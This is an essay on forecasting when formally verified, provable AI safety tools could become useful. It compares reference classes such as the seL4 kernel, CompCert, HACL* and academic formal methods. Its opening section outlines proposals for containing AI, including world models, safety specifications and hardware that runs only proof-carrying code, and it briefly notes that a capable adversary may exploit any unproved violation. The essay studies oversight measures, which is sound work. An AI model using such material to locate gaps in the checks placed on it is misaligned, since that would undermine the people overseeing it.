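# Choosing a reference class for when provable AI safety tools could pay off

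## What provable AI safety promises and how past cases are used to date it

Provable AI safety research seeks mathematical proofs, or proved bounds, about what AI systems will do or about the software that runs and contains them. Its main technique, formal verification, comes from computer science, where researchers have proved properties of programs and chips for decades. AI developers mostly rely on testing, in which they try many inputs and look for bad behaviour. A proof also covers the inputs nobody tried. Whether to fund the work depends a good deal on when it could deliver something useful. The proposals that gave the field its present shape date from 2023 and 2024, so its own record is too short to estimate this from. People therefore reason from older cases, but they disagree about which cases are relevant.

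### Formal verification in one small example

To verify a system formally is to prove that it satisfies a written specification for every input the proof covers. The specification is the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Take a function that returns the absolute value of a 32-bit whole number, meaning a number between −2,147,483,648 and 2,147,483,647:

```
function abs(x):
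    if x < 0: return -x
    else:     return x
```

Its specification has two clauses. For every 32-bit x, the result is at least 0, and the result equals either x or −x. (Without the second clause, a function that always returned 0 would pass.)

The function looks right but breaks the first clause for one input, −2,147,483,648. The range holds one more negative number than positive numbers, so +2,147,483,648 does not fit, and on typical hardware negating −2,147,483,648 wraps around and gives the same number back. There are about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a million random tests have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting the one that fails. A careful tester would try the ends of the range, and a computer could check every input fairly quickly, but a function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, too many for any computer to check.

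A proof goes by cases instead. If x is 0 or more, the function returns x and both clauses hold. If x is negative, the function returns −x, which is positive as long as it fits into 32 bits. It does not fit when x is −2,147,483,648, so the proof fails for that value. The programmer can return a wider number, or can exclude that value in the specification and prove that no other code passes it in. The proof then covers the remaining 4,294,967,295 inputs at once.

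A proof still rests on assumptions. If the programmer had modelled x as a mathematical integer with no upper limit, the original proof would have succeeded, but the program would still have failed on a real chip. Everything a proof assumes without proving is called the trusted base. It consists of the specification, the model of the hardware, and the program that checks the proof.

For software of any size, people write proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks every step mechanically. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is quick. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a complete checker for the Metamath proof system written in 300 lines of Python. An AI that writes proofs therefore need not be trustworthy. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that if the AI hallucinates, the checker rejects the invalid proof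 and the AI has to try again. The hard part is then knowing whether the AI proved the properties people care about.

### What the proposals promise

The specification of the absolute-value function mentions only numbers going in and coming out. "Do not harm anyone" is about the world outside the computer, and a proof about it needs a mathematical account of that world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches with three components:

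- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The certificate may be an outright proof or a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. If neither is available, the definition also allows an estimate that converges on such a limit with more computation.

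A sample specification appears in Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a programme at ARIA, a British public research funder. In words rather than symbols:

P(someone comes to harm when the AI controller acts, who would not have come to harm had it done nothing) < 1/10,000

The inequality is easy to write, but it is hard to define "harm" and to build a model good enough to work out who would have been harmed if the controller had done nothing.

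Any guarantee of this kind is only as reliable as the world model behind it. Dalrymple and Skalse's paper gives a formula for this: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then confidence in a system proven safe over n steps should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and about 37% over 10,000. So even a flawless proof can provide little assurance over a long run if the model is slightly wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues, which keeps n small.

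How ambitious the goal is depends on the application. The paper grades specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. Its worked examples range from translating a C program into Rust, with a proof that the two versions behave alike, to a "climate agent" whose geoengineering plans provably stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. These examples differ enormously in coverage, meaning how much of an AI system and its effects the guarantee covers. The paper also lists tasks it describes as relatively easy, including computers that provably admit nobody without valid credentials, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a provable geographical limit on where they run.

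Tegmark and Omohundro propose something more radical. They expect the powerful systems society deploys to generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks, since the insides of a language model look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, AI would rewrite them as code with a proof attached (an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis on "proof-carrying code"), and secure hardware would run only code with such a proof. AI may write the code and the proof but never the proof checker. They call this the only path to guaranteed control, arguing that if a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, a violation must exist somewhere, and a capable enough adversary may well find it.

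Critics have challenged the argument's assumption that the formal model matches the physical machine. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* singles out the claims about drones and DNA synthesis machines, and argues for extreme scepticism that verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

### The dates and precedents that proponents gave

Firm dates for provable AI safety are scarce. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in September 2023 that their approach would "soon" be technically feasible, but didn't name a year. They dated only the threat, citing forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus that put artificial general intelligence at 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition. Their precedent for rapid progress was machine learning. They suspected that automated theorem proving was as ripe for transformation as several branches of AI had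 been around 2014.

They also give a slower precedent, though only as history. Formal methods arose as a field in the 1980s, and by 2000 engineers routinely used automatic solvers to check chip designs and critical software. That is a lag (the time between a stated starting event and a stated payoff) of between ten and twenty years in one of the field's more automatic branches.

Dalrymple and Skalse's paper gives no date for guaranteed safe AI as a whole. Its statement that a full solution "may be realizable in the coming years" refers to an AI system for writing formal proofs, which is one part of one component. The paper also calls quick partial successes plausible. Its main historical comparison is with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports the claim that theory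 can make engineering safe, but it doesn't help with timing because the paper doesn't date the improvement.

Dalrymple had been more specific in 2023. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, sets out the roadmap for an earlier and more ambitious version of the idea, centred on a formal model of much of the world. Research projects would start in the third quarter of 2023, and projects inside AI companies by the end of that year. The leading companies would jointly commit to the plan in late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028, and an international consortium would be in place by 2029. Dalrymple drew his precedents from big science, expecting the world model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider and likening the organisation to the one behind the International Space Station.

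One commenter under *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* guessed, based only on intuition, that the simulation alone would take closer to 60 years than 6. One of the post's two authors revisited the plan about two years later. They admired the coalition Dalrymple had built but regretted the complete lack of prototypes, and concluded that the plan was "probably not going to happen in time".

The ARIA programme has a more modest timeline. In 2024, Dalrymple hoped to convince the world that AI systems with quantitative guarantees could reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level in under 15 years. The programme itself was meant to end with a convincing proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid.

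Both aims have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme had to make an impact sooner, and that information technology offered faster feedback. The leading idea for a first demonstration was now a formally verified firewall. The precedent was HACMS, a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA that had produced hard-to-hack verified software a decade earlier. The current plan is *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) by Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director. It has the programme running from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the budget as £59 million. Ammann adds a different kind of precedent, Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which is the theory behind SQL databases. Ammann expects other people to produce the most consequential applications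 after the programme has ended.

So the same research effort has a timeline of about three and a half years for a demonstration, but up to fifteen years, or no timeline, for what the demonstration is meant to lead to.

### Forecasting from a reference class

The 2023 roadmap is a typical example of what psychologists call the inside view, in which a planner lists a project's steps and estimates how long each will take. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed in 1979 that such estimates tend to be too optimistic, and they named this tendency the planning fallacy. The remedy is the outside view. As *Planning for the planning fallacy* explains, the planner treats the project as one member of a class and checks how the other members turned out.

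The website Read the Sequences describes a study by Buehler and colleagues in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked the students when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline, so their own experience would have given them an accurate forecast.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure, described in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006). The forecaster first picks a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to be informative and numerous enough to show a pattern. The forecaster then finds the distribution of outcomes in that class, such as how many cases took five years and how many took twenty. Finally, the forecaster places the new project in that distribution,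 at the middle unless there is good reason to move it. In 2005, the American Planning Association recommended using the method for non-routine projects to supplement traditional forecasts.

The forecast depends mostly on the first step, choosing the reference class, and there is no formula for it. In *The outside view*, Collins quotes Dan Lovallo and Kahneman as saying that it takes "both art and science". Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. One case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing in the case itself determines which class to use. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to expect two more years of life. That may be typical for everyone with the disease, while patients of the same age typically live for six years and those diagnosed equally late live for one. All three figures can be correct. In *The reference class problem is your problem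 too* (2007), Hájek argues that the problem affects not only the definition of probability as frequency but also versions of the other main interpretations.

Data can ease the reference class problem for an insurer with a million customers. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools work well for someone making many predictions at once but cannot settle the right class for an individual prediction. A forecast about provable AI safety is an individual prediction.

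AI forecasters have faced the problem of choosing a reference class before. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI, an event without precedent. The starting probability of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were chosen and combined. A forecaster could give up on reference classes because of this range, or because AI is making old classes invalid, as *You are moving out of your reference class* argues, but would then fall back on the inside view, which has a known bias. Most proponents of provable safety cite precedents in any case.

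Three reference classes are serious candidates. The first is academic formal methods, which moved from universities into industry at a pace set by publishing papers, training students and writing standards. The second is the crash programme, a funded effort such as HACMS with a fixed end date, a named demonstration target and a manager who can redirect the work. The third is the in-house team of verification specialists, who work for the organisation that owns the code and bears the losses when that code fails.

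An illustrative calculation with round numbers shows how much the estimated date depends on the choice of reference class. It starts in 2024 and assumes an academic lag of 20 years, the long end of the span from the 1980s to routine chip checking in 2000. It assumes 4 years for a crash programme, close to the length of ARIA's, and 3 years for an in-house team.

| Reference class | Assumed lag | Forecast | What has happened by then |
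|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | 3 years | 2027 | One organisation uses proofs on its own code |
| Crash programme | 4 years | 2028 | A real system has passed a demonstration |
| Academic formal methods | 20 years | 2044 | An industry uses the method routinely |

All three rows describe the same technology. For someone with short timelines, who expects AI able to automate most AI research by about 2030, the first two forecast dates are early enough to matter and the third is 14 years too late. Averaging does not help much, because equal weights give a lag of 9 years and a date of 2033, which matches none of the three forecasts.

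The estimates differ partly because they have different endpoints, shown in the last column. The 20-year figure runs until a whole industry has changed its habits, while the 4-year figure runs until a demonstration that the industry may then ignore. The starting point matters just as much. A forecaster who counted the 20 academic years from Necula's thesis in 1998 would have expected the payoff in 2018.

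## Defining the payoff and the starting date

Measuring a lag requires two dates, and a verification project usually has several candidates for each. The seL4 microkernel is a good example because it has one of the best-documented histories in the field. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can compromise everything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps this part as small as possible. seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of code, and in 2009 it became the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its source code does what its specification requires.

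### Five levels of payoff

"Payoff" can mean anything from one bug found to a whole industry changing its habits. Five levels cover the range:

| Level | Payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A flaw found | Researchers found 144 bugs in seL4's C code while trying to prove it correct |
| 2 | A property proved | They finished the proof in July 2009 |
| 3 | A real system demonstrated | A Boeing helicopter flew with seL4 on its mission computer in July 2015 |
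| 4 | Routine use in one organisation | The Chinese carmaker NIO began mass production of a car with an seL4-based operating system in September 2024 |
| 5 | Standard practice across an industry | By 2000, chip designers routinely checked their designs with automatic solvers |

The first four are partial payoffs and the fifth is full adoption.

Proof work often exposes flaws well before the proof is finished. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind the seL4 kernel, counts 160 bugs in the kernel's C code. Testing and student projects had found only 16 before the proof work on that code started in earnest. Most of the other 144 were typos, misreadings of the specification or forgotten code updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Sometimes finding a flaw is the main payoff. According to *How Could Formal Verification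 Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an article on the blog A Strange Attractor, formal verification helped find an attack on a draft of TLS 1.3, a protocol that encrypts web traffic. The attack would have let an adversary impersonate a client.

The NIO example involves no new proof of the kernel. *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024) describes how NIO started with two or three people in 2021–22, grew the team to about 40, and wrote the rest of an operating system on top of a kernel that other people had verified. This still counts as routine use because NIO ships the verified kernel in a product it sells.

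seL4 has not reached the fifth level. The slides for the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 20th Anniversary* (2024) quote an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who "would love to see" seL4 and similar technologies become more mainstream.

### Coverage is a separate scale

The five levels mostly track how close a tool is to wide use, not how much of a system's software has been proved correct. The 2009 proof covered 7,500 of seL4's 8,700 lines of C. It left out the 1,200 lines that start the kernel up, as well as 600 lines of assembly code. Any real system also runs much other software around the kernel. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that far from all the software on the HACMS vehicles had a mathematical basis. seL4's job was to isolate the unverified parts, so that a compromised camera program could not reach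 the flight controls.

Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reports that the aerospace company Collins ran its autonomy software on top of the seL4 kernel in a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. The autonomy software ran unmodified inside a virtual machine, and seL4 controlled what went in and out. The kernel's proof covers that isolation but not the autonomy software's decisions, so the proof would still hold if the software sent a drone to the wrong place.

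If every drone maker adopted seL4 tomorrow, the tool would jump to the fifth payoff level, but its coverage would stay the same. Conversely, a laboratory could prove a limit on harm to people, as in ARIA's sample specification, for an AI controller that nobody uses. A short lag for an isolation kernel is therefore weak evidence about when anyone will prove that an AI's plans are safe. seL4's developers have found wide coverage difficult even without AI. More than ten years after the first proof, Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020), in *seL4 in Australia*, still described proving the safety or security of a complete real-world system as their ultimate goal.

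### Choosing the starting event

Where to start the clock depends on who is asking:

- The first theory paper suits questions about ideas that exist only on paper, such as an AI controller with a proof based on a model of the world.
- The first working tool suits someone who already has a tool and wants to know when other people will take it up.
- The start of funding suits a funder who wants to know how soon a new grant might produce something.
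- The decision to apply the tool suits an organisation that is thinking of using an existing tool on its own system.

The theory date is the hardest to determine. Klein and colleagues trace mathematical proofs about programs back to at least the 1960s, but the first serious attempts to verify an operating-system kernel came in the late 1970s. A forecaster could reasonably start from either, and the choice changes the answer by ten years or more.

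The funding date for seL4 is clearer, though some ambiguity remains. The seL4 Foundation's *History* says the project began in 2004, when the operating-system researchers Gernot Heiser and Kevin Elphinstone teamed up with Gerwin Klein, who led the verification. The foundation's anniversary slides list a pilot in 2004 and a main project from 2005. That division looks right, since the team dates its work on the final design and proof from April 2005.

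### The dated history of seL4

In a talk given while the work was under way, Heiser (2008) described a one-year pilot followed by a three-year main project. The main project took four years and three months. In Isabelle, the proof assistant the team used, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and the team tracked its progress by counting the remaining sorries. The count reached zero on 29 July 2009.

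The proof took about 20 person-years of work, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. About 9 of the 20 went into reusable tools and libraries, and the team estimated that the proof for another, similar kernel would take 6. These figures measure labor rather than calendar time. The verification team had up to ten people, so it completed the 20 person-years of work in a little over four calendar years.

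Later proofs about the same kernel came much faster. In 2011 the team proved that seL4 can stop one program from changing another's data without permission. The proof took 7.4 person-months over four months, because the team could prove the property for the much simpler specification and carry the result over to the code.

For several years, few people outside the project could do much with the result. *Secure hypervisor microkernel ready for download* (Brown, 2011) reported that Open Kernel Labs was offering a verified kernel free of charge, but only for non-commercial evaluation. In *10 Years seL4* (2019), on the blog microkerneldude, Heiser wrote that licensing had made seL4 essentially useless for anything but research and teaching during its first five years. The team released the code and proofs as open source on 29 July 2014.

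By then seL4 was already running on the helicopter's computer. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a dated log of the group's work in HACMS, lists the official start in August 2012, seL4 running on the helicopter platform in March 2014, and a successful flight in July 2015, the earliest in the log with seL4. A better-known flight, during which the helicopter withstood cyberattacks, took place in February 2017. The developers of seL4 were on the HACMS team, so they did not need to wait for the open-source release.

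The first commercial product is harder to date. The best candidate is the AltoCrypt Stik, a USB device from the Australian company Penten that gives government staff wireless access to sensitive networks. Nally (2017), in *Aussie firm innovates for secure govt networks*, presented it as a product in September 2017 without mentioning seL4, but Connell (2020), in *seL4 developers launch open source foundation*, names seL4 as one of its key technologies. Heiser (2017) said in a talk that Penten's device was still going through a security evaluation in the UK. His 2019 blog post describes an unnamed seL4-based USB device, probably the same one, as already in use in several defence forces. The product therefore dates from about 2017, and routine use began by August 2019.

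A stricter forecaster might wait for the seL4 Foundation to endorse a product. Heiser announced the first such endorsement, of an operating system called TRENTOS, in *Interim endorsement for HENSOLDT Cyber product and training* (2021).

The table gives the lags from each starting event, in years:

| Starting event | Date | To the July 2015 flight | To routine use by August 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
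| Early proofs about programs | 1960s | about 50 | about 55 |
| Pilot project begins | 2004 | 11 | 15 |
| Main project begins | April 2005 | 10 | 14 |
| Proof finished | July 2009 | 6 | 10 |
| HACMS begins | August 2012 | 3 | 7 |
| Open-source release | July 2014 | 1 | 5 |

The same flight comes about 3 years after the start of HACMS and about 11 years after the start of the pilot. The first figure covers getting an existing verified kernel into the air on a helicopter, and the second also includes creating the kernel. NIO also began with an existing kernel and needed about 3 years. Using the 3-year figure for a tool that doesn't exist yet leaves out about 8 years.

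The 1-year lag from the open-source release is the least useful, because the release did not make the flight possible. The release date helps explain the 10 years between the proof and routine use, since the restrictive licence was in force for half of them. A new tool with an open licence from the first day would avoid that delay, but not the thorough redesign of an existing system that Heiser says most organisations have to do before seL4 can protect it.

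### Failed and unfinished projects

People study seL4's lags because seL4 worked. In the late 1970s, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tried to verify a secure version of Unix. After five person-years it had finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs. Another project of the period, the Provably Secure Operating System, never completed any substantial proofs about its code. Neither project has a lag, so a list of lags omits both and makes verification look faster and more reliable than it was. This error is called survivorship bias, and its usual symptom is a sample in which every project succeeded.

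Statisticians call a case censored when the payoff had not arrived by the time the records ended. One example is the version of seL4 that runs on several processor cores at once. In 2019 Heiser described its verification as ongoing, although slow. In September 2025 Cofer still listed seL4's multicore support as under development, and the Collins team had to run part of its software outside seL4 for that reason. The lag is more than six years, but nobody knows how much more. A forecaster who drops the case because it has no end date loses that lower bound.

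Censoring tends to make recent projects look fast. Of the projects that started in 2021, a survey made in 2024 would include only those that reached routine use within three years, such as NIO. Experts can also misjudge how long the wait will be. Heiser expected someone else to produce a verified kernel within three to five years of seL4. Ten years later, he knew of only one other verified system that could defensibly be called suitable for real-world use, and it had a much narrower purpose.

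Five cases are enough to show the effect on a median. The clock runs from the start of each project to routine use outside research:

| Project | Outcome | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| NIO's car operating system | In mass production in 2024 | 3 |
| seL4 itself | In use in defence forces by 2019 | 15 |
| miTLS, verified software for encrypting web traffic | Limited adoption after ten years of development | more than 10 |
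| seL4 on Boeing's helicopter | Demonstrated, with no routine use on record | more than 12 |
| UCLA's secure Unix | Proof never finished | never |

The two projects that reached routine use have a median lag of 9 years. The median for all five must be above 12 years, because three took longer than that or never reached routine use. The entry for miTLS is a judgement call, since *A Strange Attractor* reports limited adoption rather than none. The helicopter's entry relies on the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*, which labels the helicopter a "tech demo" and lists other systems as commercial products.

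The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, gives an estimate of the median wait. It tracks the share of projects still waiting. NIO succeeds at year 3, which leaves 4 out of 5, or 80%. miTLS and the helicopter drop out of the count after years 10 and 12, because nothing is known about them beyond that. At year 15 two projects remain, seL4 and the UCLA system, and seL4 succeeds, which halves the share from 80% to 40%. This is the first time the share falls below half, so the estimated median is 15 years, compared with 9 for the successes alone.

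Five hand-picked cases can't support a reliable forecast, especially since only two of them, NIO and Boeing, started with a finished kernel. The method also assumes that the projects that dropped out would have done about as well as the rest.

Secrecy biases the record in the other direction. The foundation notes that many seL4 products are not, or cannot be, made public, and Heiser has learned of some projects only by accident. Some organisation may have been using seL4 routinely well before August 2019, so the 15 years in the table is an upper limit.

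## How long academic formal methods took to reach industry

Software ideas are usually said to take 15 to 20 years to get from research into widespread use. This figure comes from *Software Technology Maturation* (Redwine and Riddle, 1985). The US Department of Defense worried at the time that new software methods were reaching its projects too slowly, and Redwine and Riddle wanted to know what could speed up adoption. Their figure is a natural starting point for the academic reference class.

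### Redwine and Riddle's study

As Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, recounts, experts wrote histories of individual technologies, and Redwine and Riddle dated each one's progress through six phases:

1. Basic research: people investigate ideas.
2. Concept formulation: the ideas circulate informally, and someone publishes a solution to part of the problem.
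3. Development and extension: people try the technology out.
4. Internal exploration: its developers use it on real problems.
5. External exploration: people outside the original group do the same.
6. Popularisation: the technology reaches commercial quality and spreads, with milestones at 40% and 70% of the community.

The technologies, of which there were 14 or 17 depending on the account, included Unix, compiler construction, structured programming, cost models, an Air Force regulation on software, and formal verification. They took 17 years on average, with a range of 11 to 23. Getting from the idea to a usable technology took about 9.5 years of that average, and the remaining 7.5 came afterward.

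The endpoint of the 17 years isn't entirely clear. Locklear describes it as widespread use, but Pfleeger (1998), in *Making change*, quotes it as the point at which a technology "can be popularized". On Pfleeger's reading, the 17 years end when the sixth phase begins, and full adoption takes longer.

In 1985 formal verification was in the fifth phase, with outside groups trying it. Locklear gives the status of 14 technologies, of which only six had reached the sixth phase. The other eight had no completed lag to average, so the 17-year figure presumably excludes them, including formal verification, the most relevant one here. Counting from the early proofs of the 1960s, verification had already taken roughly 15 to 25 years.

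Formal methods have still not fully reached industry. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 verified systems in real use and concluded that formal verification is not mainstream. The lag to full adoption for software verification as a whole is therefore more than 55 years. Redwine and Riddle's partial explanation for cases like this is that a broad area such as verification depends on many narrower technologies, and specific parts have to mature before the whole area can advance. Their average is therefore a better guide to a single tool than to the field.

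They would have urged caution even about a single tool, because they thought it difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others. They were more confident about what helps a technology succeed, such as a clearly recognised need, committed managers and good training. They found that adoption could be almost immediate where a crucial need already existed.

### CompCert

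A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can run. A bug in the compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. CompCert is a compiler for a large part of the C language, with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the original does. Work began around 2005, and in 2009 Xavier Leroy published an account of the verified back end, the half that generates the machine-level code. The proof took about six person-years.

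Routine use is harder to date. Huang and colleagues cite a 2018 conference paper on practical experience with integrating CompCert into projects and qualifying it (showing that it is fit for safety-critical work). That puts the lag from the start of CompCert's development to the fourth payoff level, routine use in one organisation, at no more than about 13 years.

Huang and colleagues count CompCert among the field's striking successes, while A Strange Attractor notes that only a few safety-critical applications use it and that one of the most popular developer surveys doesn't list it as an option. Both descriptions fit a tool at the fourth level, which some organisations depend on but most C programmers have never used.

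One reason is that programs compiled with CompCert can run slowly. Mainstream compilers rewrite programs to make them faster, but CompCert leaves out rewrites that nobody has proved correct. Even HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, is compiled with GCC, a standard unverified compiler, for speed.

Astrée, like CompCert, is a French success. This tool from the École normale supérieure in Paris automatically proves that C programs are free of certain run-time errors, and Airbus has used it on flight-control software. Astrée isn't among the 32 systems in the review, so the list misses some cases of industrial use.

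### HACL* in Firefox

HACL* provides the basic routines for encrypting data, signing it and checking that nobody has altered it. It was part of Project Everest, which Microsoft Research funded in 2016 and ran with the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University. *Project Everest*, a June 2026 retrospective by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, describes a five-year plan to build verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections.

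*Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F\** (2017) reports that by March 2017 the team had proved several algorithms correct in about 6,000 lines of code. Around the project's halfway point, Microsoft reported that the Firefox browser and the WireGuard VPN were already using routines from HACL\*. *The Last Mile* (2019) also lists both as users, so Firefox adopted the code at most three years after the project was funded. The Linux kernel and Python have since adopted code from the project.

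Three years is far below Redwine and Riddle's minimum of 11, partly because of the starting date. The team wrote its proofs in F*, a programming language designed for the purpose that dates from 2011. Its developers rebuilt it from scratch in 2015. Counting from 2011, the work took up to eight years to reach Firefox.

Cryptography is also an unusually good target for formal verification. The specification of an encryption routine is short and mathematical, the code is small enough for existing tools, and a tiny mistake can break the security of everything that depends on it. Mozilla could replace one routine at a time without changing the rest of the browser.

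The other part of the explanation is that Everest was unusual for an academic project. It had milestones for deployment as well as research, extra money for developers, and 21 interested researchers and engineers at Microsoft's Redmond and Cambridge sites from the start. In these respects it looks more like a crash programme, so treating HACL* as an ordinary academic case makes the academic route look faster than it is.

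### miTLS

miTLS, the verified implementation of the TLS encryption protocol, is the standard example of a proof that nobody used. A Strange Attractor contrasts it with the more popular OpenSSL, which has no such proof. The history in the Everest retrospective is more complicated, because there were two programs called miTLS.

The original miTLS was a research implementation of TLS 1.2, written in a high-level language, and its authors didn't intend it for deployment. Its low usage is therefore weak evidence of whether industry wanted verified code. The Everest team then rewrote miTLS to produce C code and support TLS 1.3. The team verified the record layer, which encrypts the data once a connection exists, and wrote a detailed pen-and-paper security proof for the handshake, in which two computers agree on keys. It never carried that proof over to the code, partly because the large team's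 priorities shifted.

Early versions of Microsoft's Windows implementation of QUIC, a newer transport protocol, used the handshake from this second version of miTLS while it was still unverified. Researchers later built on Everest's tools to produce Bert13, an implementation of TLS 1.3 with an end-to-end security proof.

miTLS is thus a poor example of industry turning down a finished product. Happily, the 15-year median wait estimated from five projects earlier stays the same if miTLS drops out.

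### Flaws in the TLS 1.3 draft

The most widely shared benefit of this work did not require industry to adopt formal methods. It came from researchers analysing the design of TLS 1.3 while the Internet Engineering Task Force was drafting it. In this kind of analysis, researchers mathematically describe the protocol's messages and an attacker who can read, alter and replay them. They then try to prove a property, for example that whenever the server accepts a client's identity, that identity is correct. If the property is false, the proof fails, and the failure can point to a sequence of messages that breaks the protocol.

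The client-impersonation attack on the draft exploited a flaw of this kind. Ahman and colleagues report that Everest found several issues in the draft, and that the standard's writers fixed them before publication in 2018. The final standard lists several Everest members as contributors.

This was a payoff at the first level, a flaw found, and it came within about two years of Everest's funding. Everyone who connects over TLS 1.3 benefits from the fixes, even if neither computer runs verified code. The timing helped a great deal, because changing a draft is much easier than replacing software on millions of machines. But an analysis of the design doesn't cover the programs that implement it. Heartbleed, one of the bugs that prompted Everest, was a mistake in a widely used implementation of TLS.

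### What consumed the time

Two recent studies have fairly consistent findings on what slows verification down. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 practitioners and analysed 29 of the interviews. Most participants worked in universities or the public sector, and 17 had helped develop tools they used, but 27 of the 30 interviews covered projects in an industrial setting. Huang and colleagues' review adds the experience of the teams behind the 32 deployed systems.

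The need for expertise came up more often than any other obstacle. Of the 29 people interviewed, 19 said verification takes a lot of expertise, and Huang and colleagues call the need for at least one expert per project the key obstacle. A company may find it easier to hire many testers than a few people who can write proofs.

Yet training engineers to use an established method can be quick. SHOLIS, a British naval helicopter project in the review, took 19 person-years of verification work, but its training was a 5-day course and a 10-day course. Experts matter more when the tools are unfinished. Everest's members say that in 2016 no tools existed for low-level verified software on the scale they wanted, and improving F* used a significant part of the project's resources.

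Twelve of the 29 interviewees had trouble with proof maintenance. Whenever the code changes, someone may have to repair the proof, and eight people complained of unstable proofs that break after a small and apparently unrelated edit. This is a problem for companies that release new versions every day. The extra work can be modest, though. The seL4 team added a large new feature with less than 10% of the original verification effort. For iFACTS, a British air traffic control system, checking a small change took seconds, compared with three hours for the first full run.

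The bigger problem is that often nobody stays to do the maintenance. Many of the projects Huang and colleagues first considered had ended at or shortly after completion, because their developers had built them purely for research. Of the 32 projects included in the review, Huang and colleagues could confirm only 21 as active. Mozilla avoided the problem by having its automated tests re-run the HACL* proofs.

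Incompatible interfaces cause another delay after the proof is finished. miTLS offers different functions from OpenSSL, so switching means rewriting the program that uses them. ExpressOS, a verified operating system in the review, failed to win users mainly because it didn't work with their existing software. Eight interviewees described connecting verified code to unverified code as a major challenge. For instance, a proof may assume that a function never receives a negative number, but unverified code can still pass it one.

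Engineers sometimes object simply to how the code looks. One interviewee recalled some who refused to accept automatically generated code because "no human would write this". Code style was also an obstacle to HACL* in Firefox.

Everest's members concluded that the best way around these problems was to supply small components that fit into existing systems. Their best example was EverParse, a tool they built to generate verified code for reading TLS messages. Microsoft's networking engineers also found it useful, which Everest's members hadn't planned. Since 2021, code generated by EverParse has checked the headers of every message passing through the network virtualisation software in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

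Sixteen interviewees worried about how slowly automated tools check proofs, and one said that waiting more than ten seconds was annoying. The finished software can also run slowly. Everest's first verified assembly code for AES-GCM, the method that encrypts most web traffic, was 6.5 times slower than OpenSSL's. To catch up, the team verified OpenSSL's own tangled code. One researcher was convinced for two days that it contained a bug, then worked out why it was correct and proved it. The team had to do the job more than once, but its verified version is now as fast as OpenSSL's or faster.

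The last obstacle is a lack of customers. Ten interviewees raised costs and benefits as a barrier, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". Twenty-two of the 29 considered how critical the software was when judging whether verification was worthwhile. Most software isn't critical enough, or the people who would pay for the proof aren't the ones a bug would harm. Verifying OpenSSL, for example, would benefit all its users, but its maintainers would bear most of the cost.

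Demand for verified code can also come from a desire for speed rather than safety. In 2017, researchers published a much faster version of Curve25519, a method for agreeing on encryption keys. Mozilla and WireGuard were interested but lost enthusiasm when testing revealed bugs. Everest then built a version that was faster than any other available implementation and used a proof to rule out the bugs.

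### Technical difficulty and absence of demand

The academic class is useful for forecasting because it contains many cases, spread over several decades and many kinds of software, and because most of them had no special sponsor pushing them into use. A university group that develops a provable safety tool today without a committed buyer can expect much the same obstacles.

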